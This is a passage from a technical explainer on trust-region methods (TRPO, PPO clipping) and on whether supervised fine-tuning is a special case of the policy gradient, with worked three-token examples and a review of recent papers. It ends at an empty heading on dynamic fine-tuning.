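# Trust-region constraints in supervised fine-tuning, and whether supervised fine-tuning is a policy-gradient method

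## What do supervised fine-tuning, policy gradients and trust regions do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model on a fixed set of example answers written by people or another model. It follows pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. SFT is a simple way to teach a model a task and takes little compute, but the model often loses some ability it had before as it improves at the task.

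In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from scores on its own attempts. RL had a related problem long before it was applied to language models, because a single update that is too large can ruin a working model. A standard remedy is a trust region, which limits how far an update may move the model from a recent copy of itself. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies a popular form of this limit to SFT. The paper justifies this by interpreting SFT as a special case of the policy gradient, the family of RL methods from which the limit comes.

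### The policy and the supervised loss

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In the vocabulary of RL, the prompt plus the answer tokens so far form the state, here called the prefix and written $s_t$. The next token is the action $a_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, with $\theta$ standing for the model's adjustable parameters. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

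$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Choosing a token appends it to the prefix with no element of chance, so all the randomness comes from the policy. With a robot on uneven ground, some also comes from the terrain.

SFT minimises the average negative log-probability of the demonstrated tokens $a^*$ in a dataset $D$:

$$L^{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^*)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)\big].$$

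Only the demonstrated token appears in the formula, but raising its probability must lower others, since they sum to one. The last layer of the model produces a number $z_j$, called a logit, for every token $j$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$. If token $k$ is the demonstrated one, then $\log p_k = z_k-\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$, and differentiating gives

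$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_j}=\mathbf{1}[j=k]-p_j .$$

The gradient is the one-hot target (a one for the demonstrated token, zeros elsewhere) minus the predicted probabilities.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the example answer contains the third. The target is then (0, 0, 1), so training pushes the logits in the direction (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9). If the example contained the first token instead, the push would be (+0.3, −0.2, −0.1), a third of the size. SFT therefore pushes the logits more when the model gives the demonstrated token a lower probability.

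A step of size one on these logits is large, but it makes the effect easy to see. The probabilities become roughly 0.459, 0.216 and 0.325, so the probability of the third token, the demonstrated one, more than triples. The second token's probability rises slightly even though its logit fell, because the first token's logit fell further. Repeating such steps on the same example drives the third token's probability towards one, and nothing in the loss stops it earlier.

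### The policy gradient

RL starts from a reward $R(y)$ for a finished answer, for instance 1 if the solution to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]$ over answers that the model itself writes. The policy-gradient theorem, usually credited to Richard Sutton and co-workers, turns this into something a computer can estimate from samples:

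$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

For a single-token answer, the proof takes one line. The expected reward is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)R(a)$, and since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, its gradient is the average of $R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)$ over answers sampled from the policy. For longer answers, the log-probability is a sum over tokens, and the same identity applies to each token's probability.

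The weight $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at the same prefix. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected remaining reward after choosing token $a$ at prefix $s$ and then following the policy, and let $V(s)$ be the average of $Q(s,a)$ over tokens drawn from the policy. Then $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The weight is positive for tokens that are better than average and negative for those that are worse, and it averages to zero under the policy.

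Using the advantage in place of the raw reward is legitimate because one may subtract from the reward any baseline $b(s)$ that depends on the prefix and not on the token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0 .$$

In the three-token model, for example, the logit gradients for the tokens are (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) and (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9). Weighted by the tokens' probabilities, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they sum to zero in every position. In the first position, the sum is 0.21 − 0.14 − 0.07 = 0. The baseline therefore doesn't change the expected value of the estimate, only its noise.

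The identity holds only if the weights in that sum are the policy's own probabilities. If an outside source supplies the third token every time, the average is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9), so adding a constant to the reward changes the update.

The baseline for a language model is often the mean reward of several answers sampled for the same prompt, as *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes. Including an answer's own reward in its baseline multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. This shrinks the gradient but does not change its direction. A leave-one-out mean, taken over only the other answers, avoids the shrinkage. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) uses one in some of its experiments.

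### Old data and the importance ratio

The policy-gradient theorem requires on-policy data, meaning text sampled from the current model. Text from any other source is off-policy, so SFT data are off-policy from the start. RL data begin on-policy but become slightly off-policy during training. Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so engineers split each batch into several updates or reuse it, and after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that generated the text. Qi and colleagues point out that even with identical parameters, the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can compute slightly different probabilities.

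The usual correction is the importance ratio, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy, the recent copy that wrote the batch:

$$r_t(\theta)=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t) .$$

The average of $r_t f(a_t)$ under the old policy equals the average of $f(a_t)$ under the new policy. In the three-token example, the ratios $r_t$ after the big step are about 0.66, 1.08 and 3.25, and their average under the old probabilities is exactly one.

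This works only if the data come from the policy in the denominator. *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO* (Liu, 2026) shows what happens when they don't, for objectives that add a penalty on the ratio. If advantages average to zero under the reference policy, the solution favours actions that are common in the data more than their advantages justify.

### Distance between policies

KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and it is not symmetric:

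$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} .$$

$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\|\pi_\theta)$ becomes very large when the new policy gives almost no probability to a token that the old one used, while $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{old}})$ becomes large when the new policy gives high probability to a token that the old one hardly ever produced. For the big step above, the two values are 0.162 and 0.206, respectively. Authors disagree about which to call "forward" and which "reverse", so it is safer to write out the order.

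A simpler measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It is 0.241 for the same step. The square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence in either direction (Pinsker's inequality).

Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example, entropy starts at 0.80, and the maximum for three tokens is 1.10. In entropy collapse, probability concentrates on very few tokens, which leaves RL little variety to explore.

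### Why the surrogate holds only near the old policy

Correcting each token's ratio does not correct the distribution of prefixes. A policy that chooses different tokens also reaches different prefixes, but the batch contains only those the old policy reached. Sham Kakade and John Langford showed in 2002 that the gain in expected reward from moving to a new policy equals the sum of the old policy's advantages, averaged over answers sampled from the new policy. Those answers are not available before the update, so RL methods maximise a surrogate that uses the new policy's token choices but weights each prefix by how often the old policy visited it.

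A toy example shows how the surrogate can go wrong. Answers have two tokens, and the reward is 1 for "b" followed by "c" and 0 otherwise. The old policy picks "b" with probability 0.1 and, after "b", picks "c" with probability 0.1, so its expected reward is 0.01. The new policy uses probabilities $q$ and $p$ for those two choices. Its true expected reward is $qp$, while the surrogate is $0.1q+0.1p-0.01$. After a small move to $q=p=0.11$, the surrogate is 0.0120 and the true reward is 0.0121. After a large move to $q=0.9$, $p=0$, the surrogate rises to 0.08 but the true reward falls to zero. The new policy reaches "b" with probability 0.9 and always fails there, but the surrogate still weights that failure by the old probability of 0.1. The true reward differs from the surrogate by $(q-0.1)(p-0.1)$, the product of the two changes, so the error is negligible when both changes are small but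 can be substantial when they are large.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), put a limit on this error. Kakade and Langford had already done so for a special kind of update, in which the new policy is a mixture of the old one and another, with a penalty proportional to the square of the mixing weight. TRPO replaces the mixing weight with a distance between policies, so that the bound covers any update:

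$$J(\pi_\theta)\;\ge\;L_{\text{old}}(\pi_\theta)-C\max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}$ is the surrogate, $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the advantage, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The two sides are equal when the new policy equals the old one, so any update that raises the right-hand side also raises the true reward.

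The constant is the catch. With $\gamma=0.99$ it is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so an update that obeyed the bound would hardly move. Schulman and colleagues kept the idea and changed the form: maximise the surrogate subject to an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$ over the prefixes in the batch,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big]\le\delta .$$

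The policies that satisfy the constraint make up the trust region. Replacing the worst prefix with the average was a heuristic at the time, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later bounded how much performance such a step can lose. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that, by Pinsker's inequality, the guarantee also holds with the new policy first in the KL divergence.

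Language models usually train without a discount, and at $\gamma=1$ the constant is infinite. Qi and colleagues derived a version for answers of at most $T$ tokens, with a penalty of $2T(T-1)$ times the largest absolute reward times the square of the worst-case total variation. For answers of 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, a worst-case total variation of 0.001 gives a penalty of about 2, which exceeds any possible gain in reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theory explains why staying close to the old policy should help, but it doesn't guarantee improvement at the step sizes people use.

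### The clipped objective

TRPO also needs second-order information about the constraint, which is awkward to compute for a large network. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (PPO), replaced the constraint with a change to the objective that ordinary gradient methods can handle:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big].$$

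The clip function returns the ratio if it lies inside the interval, and otherwise returns the nearest end of the interval. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. Training samples a batch from the old policy, updates the current policy with several gradient steps on that batch, and then uses the updated policy as the old policy for the next batch.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
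|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | raises the token |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises the token |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | lowers the token |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers the token |

Suppose the old policy gave a token probability 0.1 and its advantage is +1. The objective pushes the token's probability up until it passes 0.12. Beyond that, the minimum is a constant, 1.2, and the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −1, the objective pushes the probability down until it passes 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum, it doesn't clip tokens that have moved in the wrong direction. For example, a token with positive advantage whose ratio has dropped to 0.5 still contributes its full gradient. An unclipped token's gradient is $r_tA_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid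 s_t)$. On the first step after the old policy is refreshed, every ratio is one, so the clip has no effect and the step is an ordinary policy-gradient step.

Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The surrogate objective without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy. Clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best setting of a KL penalty whose strength adjusts during training and 0.72 for the best fixed KL penalty. The policies were networks with only two hidden layers of 64 units, far smaller than a language model, but the ranking helped make clipping the default.

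### What clipping leaves unbounded

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, identified two separate reasons why the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 does not confine the new policy to a region around the old one.

Clipping removes only the clipped token's own gradient. All tokens share the same parameters, so other tokens' gradients can still push its ratio further outside the clipping range. Momentum, which keeps the optimiser moving in recent directions, can do the same. Wang and colleagues observed ratios above 4 on almost all their control tasks, although the nominal limit was 1.2. Depending on the task, between 25% and 45% of the samples they checked met the condition under which the next step pushes an already clipped ratio further outside the clipping range.

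The other reason would remain even if every sampled ratio stayed inside the interval. The ratio concerns the one token that the batch happens to contain, while KL divergence concerns the whole distribution. Wang and colleagues proved that with three or more actions the divergence can be infinite while the sampled ratio is within its limits. In the three-token model, suppose that the batch contains the first token, whose probability stays at 0.7. The second token can meanwhile rise from 0.2 to almost 0.3 and the third fall from 0.1 to one in a million. The sampled ratio is exactly 1, and $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\|\pi_\theta)$ is 1.07, over six times its value for the big SFT step. It grows without limit as the third token approaches zero. (With the new policy first, the same change gives only about 0.12, so the theorem depends on the order that TRPO uses.)

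Even when every action is sampled, clipping does not bound the KL divergence. The clipped objective stops rewarding moves that take a probability ratio outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2, but it does nothing to bring the policy back. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions, each with probability one half, and advantages of +1 and −1. Once the first action's probability has passed 0.6 and the second's has dropped below 0.4, both terms of the objective are flat. The second probability can then fall to zero, and the KL divergence can rise to infinity, without changing the objective. If all the ratios did stay within the interval, the divergence could not exceed roughly $\epsilon^2/2$, or 0.02.

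Qi and colleagues argue against the clip because it measures policy change poorly when the vocabulary is large. Total variation equals half the average of $|r-1|$ over tokens sampled from the old policy, so the ratio for a single token gives only a noisy estimate of it. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far past any usual limit, though less than 0.01 of the probability has moved, whereas a token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, though 0.19 has moved. The clip also restricts rising tokens unevenly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *BandPO* that at $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with probability 0.08 can gain only 0.016 before the clip applies. A token already above 0.83 can never reach the upper limit, because its probability cannot exceed one.

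Clipping is still useful. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) acknowledges that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, but notes that a separate theory, mirror learning, gives it an improvement guarantee. Wang and colleagues also found that clipping does restrain the policy in practice, though less strictly than its formula suggests. It can fail when training makes many passes over each batch. In the mathematics experiments of Çağatan and colleagues, on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a clipped method became unstable at around eight passes and had collapsed by sixteen in most configurations. According to *EPIC*, developers still used token-by-token clipping to train DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, two large models released in 2026.

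## Is supervised loss a policy gradient with the advantage set to one?

Zhu and colleagues set the SFT loss beside the policy-gradient objective, which they write as

$$L^{\text{PG}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big],$$

where $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage. Two substitutions turn this into SFT: the prefixes and tokens come from the dataset $D$ instead of the model, and every demonstrated token gets an advantage of 1. What remains is the average log-probability of the demonstrated tokens. RL maximises that quantity and SFT minimises its negative, so the updates are identical. The 1 rests on the assumption that every token in the dataset is correct. A correct token should have a positive advantage, and 1 is the simplest positive value.

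The algebra is right, and others have used it too. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which appeared five months earlier, describes ordinary SFT as the case in which all positive rewards equal 1 and the source of the data is fixed and independent of the model. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, write SFT as an off-policy algorithm that gives every token from a teacher model an advantage of 1. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, start from the same value to bring several weighted versions of SFT under one formula. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a reward of 1 with a baseline of zero. (A different derivation, in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), and *GFT* (2026), keeps the model's own samples and puts the difference into the reward.)

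The harder question is whether anything that makes a policy gradient work survives the two substitutions.

### A constant advantage on the model's own text

If the model still writes its own training text but every token, good or bad, gets an advantage of 1, the expected gradient is exactly zero. This follows from the same identity that lets a baseline be subtracted without changing the expected gradient. In the three-token model, the tokens' gradients cancel when weighted by their probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A particular batch will still change the model, but only because of sampling noise. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a constant-advantage term of this kind from its update to reduce noise, which leaves the expected update unchanged because the term averages to zero.

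So the signal in SFT must come from the other substitution, the change of data source. Let $q$ be the distribution of the next token in the data at some prefix and $p$ the model's distribution. Each occurrence of token $k$ pushes the logits by the one-hot vector for $k$ minus $p$, so the average push is

$$\sum_k q_k\,(e_k-p)=q-p .$$

If the data contain the three tokens in proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average push is (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1). It becomes zero when the model's probabilities match the data's, whether or not the tokens are good. If the demonstrator makes a certain mistake 20% of the time, SFT teaches the model to make it just as often.

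Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. The expected loss at a prefix splits into two parts,

$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k = H(q)+D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),$$

and only the KL divergence depends on the model. In the example the loss is 1.122, of which 1.030 is the entropy of the data and 0.092 is the divergence that training can remove. Han and colleagues give this account of SFT as well, a few lines before they set the advantage to 1. They call it the forward KL divergence, with the teacher's distribution first. Most datasets contain only one answer per prompt, so after the first few tokens each prefix usually occurs once. The observed $q$ is then a one-hot vector with zero entropy, and a model that trains for long enough can drive the loss towards zero by memorising the answers.

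The likelihood interpretation explains the same gradient without using reward, and it also explains where training stops. The advantage interpretation doesn't explain the stopping point, because the advantage stays at 1 even when the model has nothing left to learn.

### What an advantage compares

Advantages average to zero under the policy, so they cannot all be 1. If only the demonstrated token has an advantage of 1, the advantages of the other tokens must average −0.11 when the demonstrated token's probability is 0.1, and −9 when it is 0.9. A dataset of demonstrations contains no attempts at those other tokens, so it provides no evidence for either number.

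Suppose that in the three-token model the third token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. The policy's average reward is 0.1, so the third token's advantage is 0.9. Once training has raised its probability to 0.9, the advantage is only 0.1, since the policy now does nearly as well on average as the best token. SFT keeps the weight at 1 throughout. (The push on the logits does shrink, because of the softmax.)

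*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* criticises SFT on this ground and subtracts the model's current success rate on each question from the advantage of one. A question that the model solves nine times in ten then gets a weight of 0.1, and one that it solves once in ten gets 0.9. The paper presents this baseline as a way to reduce variance. But subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged only when the samples come from the model itself. With fixed demonstrations, it also changes the objective by shifting training towards questions the model often fails, which may well be a good idea.

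Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method, compares the reward for each answer with the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. As Han and colleagues point out, the gradient disappears when every answer in the group gets the same reward. A model therefore learns nothing under GRPO from a batch of answers that are all correct, whereas under SFT, which treats every training answer as correct, it learns from all of them.

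A teacher model can supply a comparison if its probabilities are available. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text, and each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the student gives them (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the advantages are −0.34, +0.41 and +0.69, so the student learns that it overuses the first token. SFT on the teacher's text uses only the tokens the teacher generated.

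### Whose prefixes?

Even with better advantages, SFT would differ from a policy gradient because it averages over prefixes from the demonstrations rather than prefixes the model generates itself. Li and colleagues caution, about their own use of the policy-gradient formula, that even an exact average over the model's next-token choices does not make the whole answer on-policy, because the text before each token still comes from the demonstration.

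*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates SFT to behaviour cloning, which trains an agent to copy an expert's actions. Its known weakness is that a small error takes the agent to a state the expert never visited, where it has had no training and is more likely to err again. A model that departs from the demonstration at 1% of tokens reproduces a 100-token answer 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. Many departures are harmless, such as a synonym or a different order of steps, but the model then continues from a prefix that the dataset doesn't contain.

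Suppose the demonstrated answer is "b" followed by "c", but "a" followed by "d" is also correct. SFT raises the probability of "b" at the first position and of "c" after "b". It has no example of what should follow "a", even if the model usually starts with "a". With a policy gradient, the model would sample various continuations of "a" and sometimes get a reward for "d".

### When is an update on someone else's text consistent?

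Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, give a precise test for updates of this kind. They consider the family

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\Big[\omega(\tau)\,A(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a complete answer, $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the data and $\omega$ is a weight that may depend on the current model. $A(\tau)$ is the answer's reward minus a baseline that depends only on the prompt. The reward may include a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. SFT on correct demonstrations belongs to the family, with a weight of 1, a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0.

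An update is consistent, in their sense, if the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is a stationary point, meaning that the average update at $\pi^*$ is zero for every token at every prefix. This requirement is weak because a consistent update may differ from the true policy gradient everywhere else, and consistency does not guarantee that training reaches the optimum.

Few updates pass even so. Proposition 1 says that without a KL penalty, the weight at the optimum must be proportional to

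$$\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

for every answer in the data whose reward differs from the baseline. This is the importance ratio for the whole answer, with the author of the data in the denominator. With a KL penalty there is one alternative: the baseline may equal the best achievable value of the penalised reward. Every answer's advantage is then zero at the optimum, so the weights no longer matter. Cao and colleagues pursue the alternative, because the variance of the product typically grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

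What this implies for SFT is an inference from their proof. The proof shows that if the optimum is stationary, then for every answer to a given prompt

$$\mu(\tau)\,\omega(\tau)\,A(\tau)=m\,\pi^*(\tau),$$

where $m$ is the same for all answers. SFT has $\omega A=1$, so $\mu(\tau)=m\,\pi^*(\tau)$. Both sides are probability distributions up to the factor $m$, so $m$ must be 1 and $\mu$ must equal $\pi^*$. A constant weight is therefore consistent only if the demonstrator is the optimal policy.

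That condition is easier to meet than it sounds when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because any demonstrator who is always right is then optimal. But there are usually many optimal policies, and SFT leaves only the demonstrator's unchanged. Suppose the second and third of three tokens are both correct, and the demonstrations always use the third. A model with probabilities (0, 0.98, 0.02) is always right. Its policy gradient is zero because its reward never varies, yet SFT pushes its logits by (0, −0.98, +0.98), which is close to the largest push possible. SFT therefore moves the model from one optimal policy to another without increasing its reward.

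A KL penalty towards the base model, with strength $\beta$, removes this ambiguity by making the optimum unique. The optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$. If the base model's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the second and third tokens are correct, and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum is very close to (0, 0.667, 0.333), which is the base model's distribution with the wrong token removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one. Sampling from the base model and discarding the wrong answers gives almost exactly these probabilities. There is no reason to expect text written by a person or another model to follow them.

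### The model's own correct answers

SFT on a model's own correct answers is also the case that the policy-gradient interpretation fits best. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, has the model sample $N$ answers, multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its reward, and averages. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the wrong answers contribute nothing to the gradient. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) shows that if $N_+$ of the answers are correct, the REINFORCE estimate equals $N_+/N$ times the SFT update on those answers, so the two updates differ only in step size. *Limite 1B* (2026) derives the same identity for online rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on freshly sampled correct answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) starts from GRPO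 and, after some simplification, arrives at SFT on the model's answers that are both correct and short enough.

In the three-token model with two correct tokens, the success rate is 0.3. Of the correct samples, two thirds are the second token and one third are the third. SFT on these samples pushes the logits by an average of (−0.70, +0.47, +0.23), and REINFORCE pushes them by 0.3 times that, or (−0.21, +0.14, +0.07). Both methods raise the logits of the two correct tokens. If an outside demonstrator always writes the third token, SFT pushes the logits by (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), which lowers the logit of the other correct token.

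Giving the kept answers a weight of 1 is valid here because filtering gives the discarded answers a weight of 0, so the weights still distinguish successes from failures. Because the samples are the model's own, subtracting the success rate of 0.3 from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, so weights of 1 and 0 give the same gradient on average as the true advantages of 0.7 and −0.3. A dataset of outside demonstrations has no rejected attempts to receive a weight of 0.

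The supervised gradient on correct answers matches the policy gradient only up to a factor for each prompt, which depends on how the dataset is built. If the dataset keeps every correct sample, a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$ contributes in proportion to $p$, as in REINFORCE. If it keeps the same number of correct answers for each prompt, that contribution is $1/p$ times larger. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that the average gradient over correct answers alone is the gradient of $\log p$, while REINFORCE follows the gradient of $p$ itself. A prompt with a 10% success rate therefore counts ten times as much as it would in REINFORCE. With a finite number of samples the factor is smaller, because some prompts produce no correct answers. For eight samples and a 10% success rate, it is about 5.7. The paper adopts this weighting deliberately and reports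 that its models need up to 20 times fewer samples at test time than models trained with GRPO.

Corrêa and colleagues also tested how much the filter matters. They had Qwen3 4B, a small open model, attempt 1,000 tasks in Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, then fine-tuned it on its own attempts and repeated the cycle. By the fifth generation, the number of solved tasks had risen from 52 to 154 with the filter but only to 79 without it, even though the unfiltered fifth generation trained on 4,017 attempts instead of 356. Most of those extra attempts must have been failures, since no unfiltered generation solved more than about 84 tasks.

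The zero-gradient argument predicts no gain without a filter, so it doesn't explain the rise from 52 to 79. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the rise to small improvements, such as the model's better grasp of the syntax required for its plans. The argument also covers only the average over fresh samples, while real fine-tuning takes many steps on a finite batch. The filtered runs aren't pure REINFORCE either, because they keep only the shortest plan for each task and reuse solutions from earlier generations, which would need importance weights to count as on-policy.

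*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* identifies a practical drawback of discarding incorrect answers. Training is stable because the objective has an upper bound, but the model stays close to the policy that generated the data, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples.

### What the reading is good for

In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues present SFT as a special case of the policy gradient. But when they compare their own method, proximal supervised fine-tuning (PSFT), with PPO, they write that "it is not a policy-gradient RL method". They describe PSFT as a supervised objective on offline data, in which the clipped ratio works mainly as a regulariser. This description is more accurate than the one in the abstract.

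PSFT does not inherit TRPO's improvement guarantee, so the case for clipping in SFT has to rest on experiments. The guarantee concerns a surrogate that multiplies the ratio of new to old policy probabilities by the advantage, then averages over the old policy's samples. If the advantage is always 1, that average is exactly 1 for every new policy, so the surrogate cannot be used to rank policies. If the average is taken over demonstrations instead, it can rise, but it then measures agreement with the demonstrator rather than reward.

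Treating SFT as a policy-gradient method has led to new methods. A policy-gradient method involves choices about the source of the data, the weight on each token, the baseline and the limit on each update, and SFT makes the simplest choice for each. Researchers can change these one at a time. PSFT changes the limit, and *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* changes the baseline. Jiang and colleagues go further and argue that because SFT is a special case of RL, techniques that help one may help the other. This isn't guaranteed, because a technique whose justification depends on the model's own samples loses that justification on fixed data.

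RL methods can also make use of the SFT gradient. Asymmetric REINFORCE, an off-policy RL method, lowers the baseline by a constant $\delta$, which adds $\delta$ to every advantage. On the model's own samples, this would change only the noise in the gradient estimate. Cao and colleagues show that on older data it adds exactly $\delta$ times the SFT gradient, which pulls the model towards the policy that generated the data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise interprets the extra term as imitation of an earlier version of the model. In the analysis by Cao and colleagues, which includes a KL penalty, the term guards against overrating answers that the data barely cover. Their theorem sets $\delta$ below 0.005 for 10,000 prompts, so the term is small, and the rest of the training signal comes from the rewards.

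## Does an implicit reward make the equivalence exact?

With the advantage set to one, the policy-gradient formula becomes SFT only if the data comes from a source other than the model, and most of what makes a policy gradient work depends on the model's own samples. *On the Generalization of SFT*, by Yongliang Wu and colleagues, which introduced dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), gives a more careful derivation that keeps those samples and changes the reward instead.

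### The identity

Let $y^*$ be the demonstrated answer to a prompt $x$. Its SFT gradient is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$. Write this as a sum over all possible answers in which only $y^*$ counts, then multiply and divide each term by the model's probability for that answer:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

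The right-hand side looks like a policy gradient. The model samples an answer and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, and the update multiplies the reward by a weight of $1/\pi_\theta$. In the three-token model, the third token is sampled with probability 0.1 and has a weight of 10, so the average push on the logits is 0.1 × 10 × (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), which is exactly the SFT push.

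This is better than a constant advantage in two ways. First, the advantages average to zero under the policy, as they should. The weighted reward averages 1, and because the samples are the model's own, subtracting that average as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The third token then has an advantage of 9 and the other two have −1. Second, the advantages reach zero when the model matches the data, which is where training stops. If the data contain token $k$ in proportion $q_k$ and the model gives it probability $p_k$, the token's advantage is $q_k/p_k-1$.

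But the expected weighted reward is exactly 1 whether the model gives $y^*$ probability 0.1 or 0.9, so it doesn't measure how good the model is. Its true gradient is zero, and the SFT gradient appears only if we hold the weight fixed while differentiating. Li and colleagues note in an appendix to their paper on token reweighting that the two sides have the same expected gradient, but that SFT does not maximize an expected reward of this form.

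### Dynamic fine-tuning

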